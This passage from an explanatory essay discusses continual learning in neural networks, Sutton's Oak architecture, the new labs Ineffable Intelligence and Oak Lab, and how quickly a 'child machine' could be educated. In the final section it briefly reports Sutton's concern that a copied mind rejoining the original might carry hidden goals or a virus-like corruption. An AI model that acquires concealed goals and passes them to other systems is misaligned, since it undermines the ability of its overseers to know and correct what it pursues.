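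3. Every so often it takes the least useful of the others and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. A more active unit with an output of 2 and weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores only 0.06, so the program would replace it first. In one layer of 512 units, the program replaced only about one unit every 200 updates.

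Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires this kind of random renewal, though their own results are a little less clear-cut. In the test with pairs of pictures, a simple penalty on large weights was enough for the network to keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Because the tasks were equally hard, the network was getting better at learning, which is a modest version of Turing's snowball. The penalty alone worked less well for the ant, because it kept the weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking. The ant runs with continual backpropagation also used a light version of this penalty.

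The networks were also small by today's standards, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost far too much. The experiments deliberately excluded forgetting by having the network in the second test keep practising the old pictures. A learner that grows up would need to keep both its existing skills and its ability to learn, and these experiments tested only the ability to gain new skills.

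### A world too big to learn in advance

According to Sutton and Javed's *big world hypothesis*, developers can't avoid these problems by having a model learn everything it needs before its release. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. For example, two equally large systems can't hold complete models of each other. Every learner therefore has to use rough approximations, do its best in the part of the world it encounters, and learn again when it moves to another part.

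For example, no general education could have taught a new employee a particular company's habits or a particular client's tastes. Javed gives a more extreme example: some people lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights. A language model with a long enough memory could read a file about each client, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply when models kept better records. Sutton and Javed would answer that notes let a model use the concepts it already has, but a new part of the world may require new ones. Nobody has measured how often ordinary work requires new concepts.

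The hypothesis also limits what "general" can mean. Javed expects many minds that share one design but are good at different things because they have had different experiences. In that case, no single learner would become superhuman at everything, although a large group of them together might.

### How Oak would build new concepts

Sutton's design for a growing mind is called Oak, from "options and knowledge". The abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture* lists three special features. Every part of the system learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the system keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. They are easiest to follow with a simulated infant:

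1. **Construct a feature.** The system picks out something that it can detect, such as having the rattle in its hand.
2. **Set a subtask.** It makes reaching that situation a goal of its own, whether or not anyone rewards it.
3. **Learn an option.** An *option* is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop. Here it is reaching until the hand closes on the rattle.
4. **Learn a model of the option.** The system learns to predict where the option will leave it, and how much reward it will collect on the way.
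5. **Plan with the model.** It can now consider reaching and then shaking as two steps, without imagining each movement of the arm.

Features that prove useful can then be used to build more abstract ones, and the cycle repeats. Drescher's program also learned to predict the results of its actions and created new items from what it learned, but Oak is meant to do this with a neural network and in a much larger world.

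Options reduce the number of plans a robot has to compare. Suppose a robot chooses one of five movements ten times a second, and needs 20 seconds to cross a room and open a cupboard. There are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, possible sequences of movements. If the robot knows six options and needs three in a row, it has only 6³ = 216 plans to compare.

Subtasks would also let the system practise without an outside reward, as infants do. For distant goals, Sutton relies on a *value function*, a running prediction of long-term success. The founder of a company may wait ten years to sell it, but signing a large customer immediately raises the predicted chance of a sale. That increase can reward the actions that led to the signing, just as value moved back from shaking the rattle to reaching for it.

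Oak is also Sutton's answer to what he sees as a general failure of present methods. He told Patel that standard training finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but nothing in it favours solutions that work on new ones. When networks do transfer well, he said, researchers have tried many designs and kept the good ones. Transfer certainly happened in XLand, where agents learned new tasks with the help of old ones, but DeepMind chose the range of tasks they practised on, which is partly the kind of human help Sutton means.

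Javed also goes too far when he says that no system in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. DreamerV3 learned a world model and practised inside it, which at least comes close. Javed immediately narrowed his claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered itself.

Much of the design is still a plan. In 2022 Sutton and colleagues divided the work into twelve steps. Continual learning in deep networks is the second step, and in 2026 Sutton hoped to achieve it within a couple of years.

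### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Two new companies are trying to build learners of this kind. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* describes its goal as a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. Sequoia has invested in both companies, so its accounts of them are not neutral.

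Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. Three of the six new co-founders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

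Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving a research company run by the game programmer John Carmack. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) reports that the lab's algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying them. Most deep RL systems instead store past experience and train on it repeatedly. *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Nichols, 2026) reports that three investment firms led a funding round announced in November, for an undisclosed sum.

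The companies disagree about where a young machine should learn. Sequoia writes that Ineffable's learner will live "in a world built to teach it", which suggests a simulation. Sutton thinks any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, and Javed wants agents to build their own simulators so that the agents can correct them. Oak Lab is aiming to use 20 watts of power, which Javed admits is impossible with today's memory chips. Sutton reasons that efficiency improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so a version that used 2,000 watts now would be on schedule.

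Neither company appears to have published any results by early December 2026. The best evidence for Oak Lab's approach is still earlier work such as continual backpropagation, and the best evidence for Ineffable's is DeepMind's game-playing programs. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than existing ones at first, and gives this as a reason large companies won't pursue them. Poor early results would therefore be weak evidence against Oak Lab's approach, and outsiders may have to wait years for a fair test.

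### How long a machine childhood would take

Turing assumed that educating a child machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Cegłowski made a similar assumption when he predicted decades of care. But developers could shorten a machine's education in ways that aren't possible with a child.

One way to shorten a machine's childhood is to raise it in a simulation. At 100 times normal speed, 18 years would pass in about 66 days. AlphaGo Zero trained much faster than that, but it had a perfect simulator of a simple game. A child's world includes other people, and Sutton doubts that any program can simulate what goes on in their minds. Language models can now play the part of people in conversation, but a machine raised by them might also learn their mistakes. Simulation can be combined with real experience, as developers of self-driving cars have done by training mostly in simulators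 and then correcting for the differences on real roads.

The decades of childhood that Cegłowski describes would delay the first machine raised like a child but hardly affect later ones, because they could be copies of it. Sutton pointed out to Patel that every human child has to start again, whereas a company could raise one digital mind and copy it. If the first took 20 years to grow up and the company made 1,000 copies, that would average about a week of childhood per copy. Each copy would still have to learn its own part of the big world, as an adult does in a new job.

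A learner could also have many bodies at once. Suppose a childhood takes *T* years in one body, and a share *s* of it has to happen in order, because some lessons depend on earlier ones. With *N* bodies that share everything they learn, it would take

*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

If childhood takes 18 years with one body (*T*), 1,000 bodies would shorten it to about 1.8 years if 10% of the learning must happen in sequence (*s*), and to just over two months if *s* is 1%. Nobody knows the right value of *s*. Some skills must be learned in order, since a robot has to stand before it can practise walking, but thousands of robots can practise standing at the same time.

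The formula also assumes that the bodies can combine their lessons perfectly, but Sutton is not sure they could. A copy that has spent months on a new subject may have changed too much to rejoin the original, and what it brings back might contain hidden goals or the equivalent of a virus. He told Patel that a mind could lose itself by absorbing others.

All these savings depend on how much experience the learner needs. If a child machine needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, as language models do with words, and had to get it all in the real world, 1,000 bodies learning in parallel would still take 18 years to grow up.
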